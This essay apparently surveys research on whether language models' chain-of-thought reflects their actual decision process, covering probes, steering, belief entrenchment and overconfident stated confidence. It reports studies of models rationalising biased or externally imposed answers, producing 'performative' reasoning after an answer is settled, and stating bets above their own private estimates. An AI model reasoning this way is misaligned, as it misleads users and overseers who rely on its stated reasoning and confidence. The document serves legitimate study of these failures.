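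Two sets of experiments from 2023 shaped this field. Miles Turpin and colleagues put a bias into the prompt and found that models gave plausible explanations that didn't mention the bias behind their answers, as *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) and several other papers recount. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer. If the answer stops changing early on, the rest is probably what they call post-hoc reasoning, produced after the model has reached its conclusion. They also inserted mistakes, paraphrased the reasoning and replaced it with filler. They caution that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful and that other reasoning can be unfaithful.

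Cox and colleagues repeated two of these tests on five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, using four kinds of two-option question. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed no more than 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with reasoning that contained a mistake had a larger effect. On questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, it changed more than half of every model's answers. So a model may not need its reasoning to reach an answer, yet still change that answer when someone else inserts bad reasoning.

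All these tests alter the prompt or the reasoning. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, instead looked for the problem in ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions in which the second reverses the first, so answering "yes" to both or "no" to both is a contradiction.

In one pair of questions, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat. It answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning in one of them that the river is in India, in the northern hemisphere, and the salt flat is in Argentina, in the southern. By the same reasoning, the salt flat is south of the river, but when asked whether it is, the model answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. The reasoning in one of these was that "south of" is not meaningful for places on different continents.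 In other pairs, models changed the facts between questions, for instance by giving the same film two release dates.

The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general tilt towards "yes" or "no" on similar questions. By this strict standard, the rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. Claude's rate rose slightly when it could use up to 64,000 tokens for reasoning instead of 1,024, because it sometimes made up reasons for answers to questions it had previously declined to answer.

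Reversing a question might also change which facts a model recalls, and the model could then honestly base its answer on those facts. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled this out. They think rationalisation is more likely, partly because the changes to the facts are systematic and partly because they could detect some of the bias inside the model before it began to reason.

The low rates for reasoning models are encouraging, but the test catches only leanings that lead to contradictions. A model that settles on the right answer immediately and then writes a page of unnecessary reasons will pass. Other tests give much worse results. Cox and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models acknowledged using a hint in fewer than 20% of samples. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), a 2026 evaluation of 12 open-weight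 models found faithfulness rates between 39.7% and 89.9%, and training method predicted the score better than model size did. These percentages measure different things, so they can't be combined into one rate of faithfulness.

Telling a model to disregard an answer it can see doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) examines models that are given a question and its answer and must write reasoning to connect them. Telling the models to ignore the answer tied their reasoning to it more closely. Having them first write an abstract outline of the reasoning worked better.

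### Reading the answer before the reasoning ends

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the model's final answer from these numbers. If the probe succeeds using activations from early in the reasoning, they contained information about the answer before the model stated it.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a large reasoning model's final answer from its unfinished chain of thought: a probe, an instruction to the model to answer at once, and a separate model that read only the text. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU-Redux, an exam covering 57 subjects, the first two methods were accurate from near the start, well before the text revealed an answer. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence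 in one answer stayed at or above 90% throughout.

One of these questions asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe was over 90% confident from the first step, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. A reader would naturally take the repeated comparison as a sign that the model was undecided.

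On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods by contrast began near chance and improved gradually, so the text better reflected what was happening inside the model. The probe and the text-reading model gained accuracy at different rates as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference in rate was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some mismatch remained on hard questions.

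*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports a similar division within single chains of thought. Models typically make temporary guesses and then, often in one step, settle on an answer well before the reasoning ends. The later steps leave the probability of that answer unchanged. Stopping once the answer had settled shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little effect on performance.

Some decisions can be read even earlier. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether two small reasoning models would call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. They scored their probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "tool" case above a random "no tool" case (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Before the first word of reasoning, the score was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and test set. The decision read at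 that point matched the one read at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

They then steered the models by pushing their activations towards or away from calling a tool. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, while steering in an unrelated direction reversed none. The models often wrote reasons for the reversed decision. For example, a user asked one model to play "Baby Shark" when the only tool available controlled the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music, but when steered, it decided that the right response was to set the volume to 100.

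Cox and colleagues found the same behaviour in their small models. After steering, one model claimed that Lionel Messi is a basketball player to support the wrong answer. In other cases, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. Both teams kept steering while the model wrote, and Cox and colleagues point out that this may have pushed the final answer directly. So the experiments show that models can rationalise a decision imposed from outside, but they are weaker evidence of how often models do so unprompted. Steering had little effect when Cox and colleagues tried it on a reasoning model.

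### What a successful probe can miss

A probe may also be detecting something other than a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) note in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a model about to write a name must already hold information about that name, whether or not it is the final answer. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and looked at the moment just before it first named a wrong candidate. A probe trained to predict the next name was right 96.6% of the time, while one trained to predict the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing.

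Han and colleagues found the reverse in Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, on MMLU questions. The final answer was much easier to read than the next option the model would mention, and was readable before the reasoning had mentioned any option. When the model answered wrongly, the probe predicted its wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one only 11.5%, so it was tracking the model's answer, not just the correct one. The two experiments differ in model, task and type of probe, and they couldn't determine which difference explains the opposite results. They also stress that a readable answer doesn't show when the model committed to it, since a model may favour an answer and still change it.

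### Where reasoning does change the answer

Reasoning seems to matter most where the quick answer is poor, and Cox and colleagues' four tasks show this fairly well. The figures below are averages over their five models. The probe reads the activations just before the reasoning starts.

| Task | Accuracy gained by reasoning | Probe score (AUC, the same measure as AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 1.2 points | 0.996 |
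| Judging social behaviour | −0.2 points | 0.996 |
| Judging statements about sport | 9.4 points | 0.910 |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 points | 0.748 |

On the first two tasks, a probe could predict the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began, and reasoning added next to nothing. Early predictions were much less reliable on logical deduction. But the link between early predictability and the benefit of reasoning is looser than the averages suggest. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points on logical deduction, more than any other model, and also had the highest probe score on that task. An early leaning can therefore predict the final answer fairly well and still leave many answers for reasoning to correct.

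Han and colleagues' puzzles are a more extreme case. Before Qwen3.5-4B began to reason, their probe could predict the model's final answer no better than chance, but the model solved 98.7% of the puzzles with reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B scored 17.8% (chance level) when it answered directly and 51.1% when it reasoned first.

*Why2Speak* (2026) tests a model that has to decide whether to intervene, both with and without reasoning first. When the model answered without reasoning, a probe could read the decision from the prompt almost perfectly, with a score of 0.997. When it reasoned first, the score at the same point was 0.664, close to the 0.631 from the text alone, and rose sharply only near the end of the reasoning. The same kind of decision can therefore form before the model writes anything or, if it reasons first, during the reasoning.

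Reasoning can also overturn an answer the model strongly favours. Boppana and colleagues describe a case in which DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of Python 3 code outputs. The model first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90% as the model worked through the options. At step 38 the model considered the differences between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. Steps where the model reconsidered or backtracked were about twice as common in responses where the probe had not been highly confident throughout.

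On common-sense and analytical questions, where reasoning often improves accuracy only slightly, the type of training seems to affect how models revise their initial answers. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* that models trained on the output of stronger reasoning models often changed their initial answers. When other reasoning models changed theirs, they were more likely to be correcting a mistake.

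## Measuring whether reasoning drifts towards its starting opinion

Most of the experiments so far relied on a known correct answer or on access to a model's internals. But people also ask models questions whose answers are unknown or disputed, such as whether a government will fall next year or whether a tax is fair. The Martingale Score, which He and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, is a test for such questions. It is meant to detect belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency to move further in the direction of one's starting opinion, whatever the evidence. A single answer can't reveal this, because a model that moves from 70% to 90% may have thought of a good argument. It is harder to explain a consistent pattern over hundreds of questions by good arguments alone.

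### Why the next update should be unpredictable

Suppose a forecaster gives a party a 60% chance of winning an election, but expects to say 70% after another hour of thought. That expectation already gives her grounds to say 70% now. Her current figure is coherent only if it equals the average of the figures she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. For the same reason, average confidence in McKenzie's hula-hoop example stays level when the questioner weighs the answers correctly.

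The rule is about averages, so a forecaster can still expect the next piece of news to raise her estimate. If she is at 90%, she might think the news will raise it to 95% nine times out of ten and cut it to 45% the tenth time, which still averages 90%. She can also predict that an update will be small if there is little left to learn.

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. If b is the reasoner's belief and Δb is the next change in it, the property is:

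E[Δb | prior = p] = 0, for every p between 0 and 1

To test for violations, He and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts the change from the prior:

Δb = β₁ · prior + β₀ + error

The Martingale Score is the estimated slope, β₁. The slope is the covariance of the change and the prior, divided by the variance of the prior. If the expected change is zero at every prior, then the average change and the average of the change multiplied by the prior are both zero, so the covariance and the slope are also zero. A positive slope means that beliefs that start higher tend to rise more, or fall less.

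If the slope is 0.1 and a model starts at 0.8 on one question and 0.3 on another, its expected updates differ by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.05 on the first step. If β₀ is −0.05, the first belief rises by 0.03 and the second falls by 0.02, so both move away from 0.5. After five steps under the same rule, they would be at about 0.98 and 0.18.

But the slope alone doesn't show that both beliefs are moving away from the middle. If β₀ were zero, they would rise by 0.08 and 0.03, and the second would be moving against its starting opinion. The difference between the two changes would still be 0.05 and the score 0.1.

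A model can also reason badly and still score zero. A model that drifts towards "yes" by the same amount on every question scores zero, because β₀ absorbs the drift. A model that never changes its mind, even when it reads strong evidence against its view, also scores zero. The score detects beliefs that grow more extreme, which is only one of the things people mean by stubbornness.

### How He and colleagues collected the beliefs

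The study covered six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. They answered three kinds of question:

- Forecasting: questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, two sites where people predict events. The outcomes became known after the models' training data ended.
- r/ChangeMyView: opinions from a Reddit forum where people post a view they hold strongly and invite others to argue against it.
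- OpenReview: papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR. The model played the part of an area chair, who decides whether to accept a paper after reading the abstract, the reviews and the replies.

Each model worked under three conditions. In the first, it had no system prompt (standing instructions that come before the question). In the second, a critical-thinking prompt told it to consider that it might be wrong and to be cautious about reinforcing its existing beliefs. In the third, a "prior-conforming" prompt told it to argue only for its existing belief and never hint at the opposite view. In half of the 108 settings, the models reasoned step by step (chain of thought), and in the other half, two copies of the same model debated from opposite sides.

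GPT-4o was the judge model and scored each step. It was instructed to give its own view, as an outside observer, after reading that step and everything before it. The first step was left blank to record the judge's view before it had read any reasoning. The score therefore tracks what an attentive reader would come to believe. This is sensible to measure if the worry is that models mislead their users, but it may differ from the confidence of the model that wrote the reasoning.

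### Entrenchment in nearly every setting

With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 settings had positive scores, and 48 of those were statistically significant. The published average scores per step are 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView and 0.086 for OpenReview. If beliefs moved away from 0.5, a score of 0.037 would take the model that started at 0.8 to about 0.86 after five steps. With chain of thought, every model scored higher on r/ChangeMyView than on forecasting under every prompt, so entrenchment was worse on questions of opinion, where nobody can check the answers.

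The published OpenReview average leaves out the minus signs on three scores. With the signs kept, the average is about 0.057. The table below gives signed averages calculated from the individual scores.

| Questions | No prompt | Critical thinking | Prior-conforming | All chain of thought | All debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.062 | 0.037 | −0.010 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.112 | 0.102 | 0.072 |
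| OpenReview | 0.086 | 0.087 | −0.002 | 0.057 | 0.143 |

(The three prompt columns cover chain of thought only.)

Telling the models to think critically made very little difference. He and colleagues report overall averages of 0.072 with the critical-thinking prompt and 0.075 with no prompt, a gap well within the margin of error. The average fell more in forecasting, but nearly all of that drop came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which went from 0.076 to 0.007. Three of the other five models scored slightly higher with the prompt. He and colleagues suggest that training has already given models most of the benefit of such a prompt. Another possible explanation is that a general warning doesn't specify which of its reasons the model should doubt.

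The three negative scores all come from OpenReview under the prior-conforming prompt, even though that prompt was supposed to produce entrenchment. This may be because the models argued in the same direction about almost every paper. If a model pushes all papers towards acceptance, those that start low have the most room to rise, so the slope turns negative. A model that ignored the reviews would then get the same kind of score as one that overreacted to them.

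### Mixed results for debate

Debate seemed to remove entrenchment in forecasting. Twelve of the 18 scores were negative, and none differed significantly from zero. In OpenReview, however, all 18 debate scores were positive and 11 were significant. Their average was well above the average for chain of thought.

Pooling all the settings, He and colleagues conclude that debate reduces entrenchment. Beliefs moved less in debates, as one might expect when each side answers the other. The conclusion may be right on average, but it's a poor guide for anyone who wants to use debate to review papers. Debate and reasoning are also hard to compare step by step, because a speech and a paragraph of reasoning are different units.

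### Does entrenchment make answers worse?

Settings with larger Martingale Scores also tended to have worse Brier scores. For forecasting with chain of thought, the fitted line gives a Brier score slightly below 0.25 when there is no entrenchment. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, and forecasts were worse than that at a Martingale Score of 0.04. The association held when He and colleagues controlled for question type, model, prompt and reasoning technique. They did not establish it for OpenReview, where they suspect acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as correct answers.

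He and colleagues describe the link in forecasting as causal. Their best support is the prior-conforming prompt, which they imposed themselves. It doubled the average forecasting score, and the reasoning under it brought beliefs no closer to the truth. But the prompt also told the model not to mention any opposing arguments, which could make a forecast worse even if confidence did not rise.

A more basic problem is that a hedged opening followed by a firm ending shows that the two statements are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. Suppose a model starts at 80% on a hundred claims and reasons its way to 95% on each, then starts at 20% on another hundred and ends at 5%. Its Martingale Score is 0.5, far above any score in the study.

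If 95 of the first hundred claims and 5 of the second hundred are true, the opening opinions were underconfident and the reasoning corrected them, so the Brier score improves from 0.07 to about 0.05. If 80 and 20 are true instead, the opening opinions were exactly right and the reasoning made the model overconfident, so the Brier score worsens from 0.16 to about 0.18. The Martingale Score can't distinguish the two cases because the beliefs moved in the same way in both.

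He and colleagues report that reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average. They measured this by the distance between the belief and the outcome, which rewards overconfidence. In the bridge example, where 60% of such claims are true, raising the belief from 60% to 93% on every claim reduces the average distance from 0.48 to 0.41, even though the Brier score gets much worse. Comparing Brier scores at the start and end of the same reasoning would be more informative.

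### Could the ratings create the effect?

A judge's ratings contain errors, and the rating of the prior appears on both sides of the regression. If the judge rates the prior 0.1 too high and the next step correctly, the belief will appear to fall by 0.1 more than it did. Beliefs that the judge overrates therefore tend to appear to fall, and those it underrates tend to appear to rise, which makes the estimated slope too low.

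Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, worked out the size of this bias. If V is the variance of the true priors and σ² the variance of the random errors, a perfectly coherent reasoner will get a score of about:

−σ² / (V + σ²)

If the true priors have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, this is −0.1, and a true slope of 0.2 would appear as 0.08. Random error therefore can't explain He and colleagues' positive scores, and the real entrenchment may have been stronger than they measured.

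An error that is the same at every step, such as rating each one 0.1 too high, cancels out of the change and so can't produce a positive slope by itself, but an error that grows in the direction of the starting opinion can. The judge may have made this second kind of error. It rated all the steps of an answer in a single pass, with its earlier ratings in context as it wrote the later ones. This is also one-stream generation, so the judge's ratings may have drifted in the same way the study was trying to detect in the answers.

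The judge might also have been reacting to how an argument unfolds. Imagine a model that gives its reasons one paragraph at a time and is 80% confident throughout. A reader who starts at 60% may become more confident with every paragraph. In that case the reader, not the model, has failed to foresee where the argument is going.

He and colleagues checked their judge against three other models and two people. Its ratings correlated with the other models' at between 0.75 and 0.78, and with the two people's at 0.72 and 0.88, on about 20 problems each. This is good evidence that the judge's ratings weren't arbitrary. It is weaker evidence about drift, because the other raters may also be swayed by a confident ending. Rating each step in a fresh context, without the earlier ratings, would be a better check on the judge's own drift.

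### What happens when new data arrive

He et al. studied how models reason from information they already have and left the search for outside evidence to future work. DeepSeek R1, their only model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, was significantly less prone to entrenchment than the others, though all nine of its chain-of-thought scores were still positive.

Akke and colleagues reused the score in a setting with plenty of new data and got the opposite result. They had five reasoning models from late 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose chemistry and biology experiments in batches. After each batch, the models received real results from published datasets. A judge model read the reasoning from each round and estimated the tested model's confidence that each option, such as a particular solvent, belonged to the best combination.

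To remove the bias from random rating errors, the researchers used the belief from one round earlier as a stand-in for the prior, since its error doesn't affect the latest change. For a simulated Bayesian reasoner with noisy ratings, the original formula gave a score of −0.035, which would wrongly suggest overreaction, and the corrected formula gave 0.002. The correction assumes that errors in different rounds are unrelated, so it wouldn't remove the kind of drift that may have affected He and colleagues' judge.

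Even after correction, the slopes were negative for all five models. Their beliefs moved further in response to new results than a coherent reasoner's would, especially after the first batch. This also happened when the researchers replaced the names of the chemicals with neutral labels, or disguised the task as a choice among cars, animals and trees. The researchers found the same pattern when they inferred beliefs from the experiments each model chose. There is some doubt about what these beliefs are, however, because a model that deliberately tries a different solvent in each round might appear to keep changing its beliefs.

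The two studies needn't contradict each other. A model with no new information may move further towards its first opinion as it reasons, and the same model may give too much weight to a few new results. Both behaviours would be consistent with relying too heavily on the context, whether it contains the model's own argument or a short table of data. Akke and colleagues found some support for this. When they removed the table of past results from the context and let the models use the data only through a statistical tool, the models explored uncertain options much more, though the effect on their overall success was mixed.

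Models don't always overreact to new evidence either. *DERELAB* (2026) tests reasoning about general rules with exceptions by giving models evidence that conflicts with their earlier conclusion, and finds significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. Thinking mode suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B, which is consistent with the lower scores for DeepSeek R1. These results cover only two models, but they suggest that He and colleagues' averages may overstate the problem for current reasoning models.

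### Testing and training without a judge

A model's answer probabilities can be used to measure drift without a judge. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. The model's own answers give it no new information about the world, so its average probabilities should stay the same. Instead, they shifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then stabilized. An earlier study, *Are Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied a martingale test to how models learn from examples in a prompt and, according to Kim and colleagues, found violations in artificial tasks.

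This confirms that models can be incoherent even when a judge's errors play no part. It doesn't confirm entrenchment, because the task involves no reasoning and the probabilities can shift in any direction. Models may also update their stated beliefs less well than their internal ones. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tested models in games and found that, in early rounds, belief updates measured inside the models were much closer to the Bayesian ideal than the updates the models stated.

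He and colleagues suggest using their score as a training objective. Using it alone would be risky, because a model could reach a perfect score of zero by never changing its figure. Kim and colleagues trained for a related kind of coherence by penalising drift over repeated answers. They report less drift with no loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BRIAR*, also use the martingale property, but to work out which steps of a solution deserve credit during training. They track the chance that a model will reach the correct answer if it continues from a given point. This chance is a martingale by construction, however badly the model reasons. If a model always defended its first guess, the chance would jump to 0 or 1 as soon as it guessed and stay there.

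## Stated confidence that exceeds the evidence

He and colleagues had a judge model estimate confidence from the text of an answer. Other researchers ask the model to rate how sure it is, for example from 0 to 100. The rating may not correspond to anything inside the model, but users see it and may act on it.

### Debates that both sides expect to win

Debates with one winner can be used to test stated confidence without an answer key. Half of all debaters win, so their average confidence in winning should be 50%. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) applied this test to ten models, including GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in 60 debates on six policy motions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech, and after each one the model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. The two sides wrote their opening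 speeches at the same time, so each model made its first bet after writing its own case and before reading its opponent's.

The average first bet was 72.9%. It rose to 77.7% after the rebuttal and 83.3% after the final speech, even though each model had by then read two opposing speeches. If every debater had bet the average, the Brier score would have worsened from about 0.30 to 0.36, compared with 0.25 for always betting 50%.

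In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended at least 75% confident of winning, which Prasad and Nguyen call mathematically impossible. That claim is slightly too strong, because each side had seen its own latest speech but not its opponent's, and two debaters who have just written excellent speeches may reasonably both be hopeful. This could explain some individual debates, but it can't explain the averages.

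A model might also predict that it will win because it rates its opponent as weaker. To rule this out, the researchers had models debate copies of themselves.

| Opponent and information given | Opening bet | Final bet | Debates where both sides ended at 75% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| A copy, described as equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| A copy, with the chance given as exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
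| A copy, with both sides' bets visible | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Giving the models the right answer brought the average opening bet to 50%, but GPT-4o-mini still bet 57% on average and Gemini 2.0 Flash only 36%. The average rose again as the debate went on. College debaters are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2007 study in which debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average, though their estimates varied much more than the models' did.

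The models placed each bet straight after writing a speech meant to persuade, so they may have treated their own advocacy as evidence. Alternatively, being assigned a side may have made them confident from the start. A bet before the first speech would have helped to separate these explanations, but none of the four set-ups included one.

When both sides could see the bets and a model's private explanation included its own estimate, the bet differed from that estimate in 20.4% of cases, usually because the bet was higher.

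### Confident but incomplete lists

Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, wrote 1,700 problems that have many correct solutions, where the task is to find them all. In some, the model had to list every course timetable without clashes, and in others, every subset of a list of whole numbers that adds up to a target. The researchers used a program to find all the solutions, so they could calculate each model's recall, the share of solutions it found. Each model gave its full answer and then its confidence.

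They compared the two using the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's calibration curve and a perfect one, with recall in place of accuracy. On the timetables, the error was above 78 percentage points for all three models that wrote a short chain of thought. Among the three that reasoned at length, it was in single digits for OpenAI's o4-mini but above 56 points for the open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1. As the number of possible timetables grew, the models with short reasoning found a smaller share of them but remained just as confident, while those with long reasoning became less confident.

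How overconfident the models are depends on what their stated confidence refers to. If it refers to whether a list is complete, it should be the probability that nothing is missing. A model that knows it has found nine out of ten solutions should then answer near zero, but its ideal answer under this scoring is 90%. A model might instead take the question to be about whether its listed solutions are valid. On the subset problems, 86% of the solutions that Qwen3-8B listed after long reasoning were valid, but it found only 21% of all the solutions. An answer of 86% would be correct for validity but 65 points too high by the study's measure.

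The comparison of short and long reasoning is also partly a comparison of different models, such as GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, because only Qwen3-8B appears in both groups. Guan and colleagues provide better evidence with an experiment in which they stopped a model's reasoning after a set number of rounds of reflection and took its answer. With more rounds, the model found more solutions and stated less confidence. Adding "Wait, there may be other solutions" after a short answer also helped models find more solutions, but reduced overconfidence only slightly.

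### Counting one source several times

In the bridge example, a model's confidence rose from 60% to 93% because it treated its own sentences as independent evidence. Measuring how much real models double count requires knowing exactly how confident they should be. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) introduces a test where the correct confidence can be calculated. The test uses reports supplied in the prompt instead of sentences the model wrote itself.

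Two sources each make three reports on whether a statement is true, and each report has a 65% chance of being right. Dependence between reports from the same source varies over four levels, from independent errors to complete agreement, where the second and third reports add nothing. The prompt gives the starting probability, the reliability of the reports, which ones share a source and how strongly they depend on each other.

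Suppose the statement starts at 50% probability and all six reports say it is true. An independent report has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86.

- If all six reports are independent, the odds are 1.86⁶, or about 41 to 1, which is 98%.
- If each source's reports always agree, there are really only two reports, and the odds are 1.86², or about 3.4 to 1, which is 78%.

Two of the six models were almost perfect. Over 2,976 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 missed the correct probability by more than 0.001 only twice, and GPT-6.1 Sol only once. Three others gave far too much weight to repeated reports. When three agreeing reports were worth only one, Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as 2.9 independent reports, Qwen2.5-32B as 3.4 and Gemma 3 27B as 5.5. In the example above, Haiku's weighting would give about 97%, while the correct figure is 78%. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight and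 stayed close to the starting probability.

Double counting accounts for only part of the excess. Haiku also gave three independent reports a weight of 3.9, when it should have been 3. It seems to overweight evidence in general and to discount shared sources too little.

Every prompt identified the reports that shared a source, but that information alone evidently wasn't enough for three of the models. Listing the reports under a heading for each source made almost no difference on average to the four commercial models. Shao and colleagues then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. This helped Haiku, Qwen and Gemma when the other reports were redundant. Haiku's average squared distance from the correct probability fell from 0.031 to 0.001.

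Following the same instruction means discarding real evidence when the reports are independent. On those reports, it made four of the six models worse, including Opus and Sol, which abandoned correct answers because they followed it exactly. A milder note that warned against both overcounting and undercounting did almost no harm, but it reduced Haiku's error on fully dependent reports by only 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the strict instruction.

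Whether such an instruction helps therefore depends on the model and on how closely the sources are related, which a user often won't know. An exploratory follow-up replaced the exact figures for dependence with a verbal description. Opus then matched the answer based on full information in only 319 of 998 cases, and Sol in 435. Some loss was unavoidable because the models no longer had the numbers needed to calculate that answer, but evidence in ordinary use seldom includes those numbers either.

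The layout of evidence can also affect how much weight it gets. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small open-weight models 160 words from one document supporting one side of a disputed question, either as a single record or as four records of 40 words. Splitting the text added no evidence, but it raised the probability of the supported answer, relative to the opposite answer, by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging passages from four separate sources into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points. The direction of the effect was the same when both versions had equal length and the same number of slots.

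Liu and colleagues measured the probabilities of two prepared answers, and a model's stated confidence might respond differently. It may be reasonable for a model to treat four records as four sources when it has no information about their origin. So the double counting comes partly from the software that divides documents into records. To fix this, Liu and colleagues propose grouping related records and removing copies before the model reads them.

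Real evidence usually has no exact answer to compare a model's confidence against. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), models saw up to 16 pieces of evidence about a hypothesis. On average, the full set multiplied the odds that Qwen3 gave to the correct verdict by about 2.7 when it answered without thinking, compared with 1.4 for Claude Opus 5. Both moved towards the truth, but we can't tell from this whether Qwen3 overreacted or Opus was too cautious.

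### Confidence for each piece of evidence

Asking a model for a confidence figure for each fact might reveal weak evidence that a single figure would hide. *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models* (Ishii, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) tested this on questions that combine two or three facts, such as which of two film directors won an Academy Award first. In one response, the model wrote each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, with a confidence figure for each fact, and then gave its answer with a confidence figure for that answer.

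The table shows accuracy and calibration error for the answer on 1,000 Japanese questions.

| What the model wrote | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 4 Maverick | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with confidence | 52.8% right, error 36.3 points | 54.4% right, error 42.2 points | 47.3% right, error 49.5 points |
| Facts, then answer with confidence | 65.0% right, error 28.0 points | 65.9% right, error 32.6 points | 52.6% right, error 44.0 points |
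| Facts with confidence, then answer with confidence | 65.4% right, error 26.6 points | 66.0% right, error 24.0 points | 54.2% right, error 42.6 points |

The structure improved calibration for all three models, but for GPT-4.1-mini and Phi-4 this was probably because their answers got better, not because they became more cautious. If nearly all the calibration error was overconfidence, which seems likely with gaps this large, average confidence was roughly accuracy plus that error. By this estimate, GPT-4.1-mini's average confidence was about 89% when it wrote only an answer and 92% with the full structure, while Phi-4's was about 97% in every version. But Llama's average confidence fell from about 98% to 90% when it rated each fact, while its accuracy stayed the same.

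These figures are for stated confidence. Ishii and colleagues also estimated confidence by sampling ten responses and counting how often the same answer appeared. By this measure, writing out the facts improved calibration for GPT-4.1-mini but made it slightly worse for Phi-4, whose calibration error rose from 14 to 16 points.

For individual facts, sampling was much better calibrated than asking the model to state its confidence. The calibration error was between 11 and 19 points with sampling and between 30 and 51 points with stated confidence. Sampling also made it easier to find correct answers that rested on false facts, but it requires ten responses instead of one.

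Even perfect agreement between responses doesn't guarantee that a claim is true. Of 90 false claims that had received the maximum confidence under sampling, about half were near misses, such as 1873 for 1871. In nine cases, the model had copied the claim from the question. For example, a model asked which of two cities has the azalea as its flower might state that the first city does, whether or not that is true. If the question leads the model to make the same mistake every time, more samples won't expose it.

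Separating a model's confidence rating from its evidence may make the rating less accurate. In a small preliminary test on 120 questions, the calibration error for answers was 26.3 points when the model rated its confidence in a separate message, compared with 11.3 when it did everything in one response (both after a statistical correction). The model may lose information it had while answering if it rates its confidence later. The test only moved the rating, so it doesn't show what would happen if a model checked the facts in a fresh context.

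### When longer reasoning helps

Guan and colleagues found that confidence was lower and better calibrated when reasoning was longer. This may be partly because harder problems need more reasoning, but that can't explain the experiment in which they stopped the same reasoning at different points. Shao and colleagues' test also suggests that writing out the working helps with calculation. When they told Haiku not to show its reasoning, its average output fell from 189 tokens to 15, and the number of answers within 0.001 of the correct probability fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2025 study by Yoon and colleagues that suggests reasoning models are better calibrated on factual questions.

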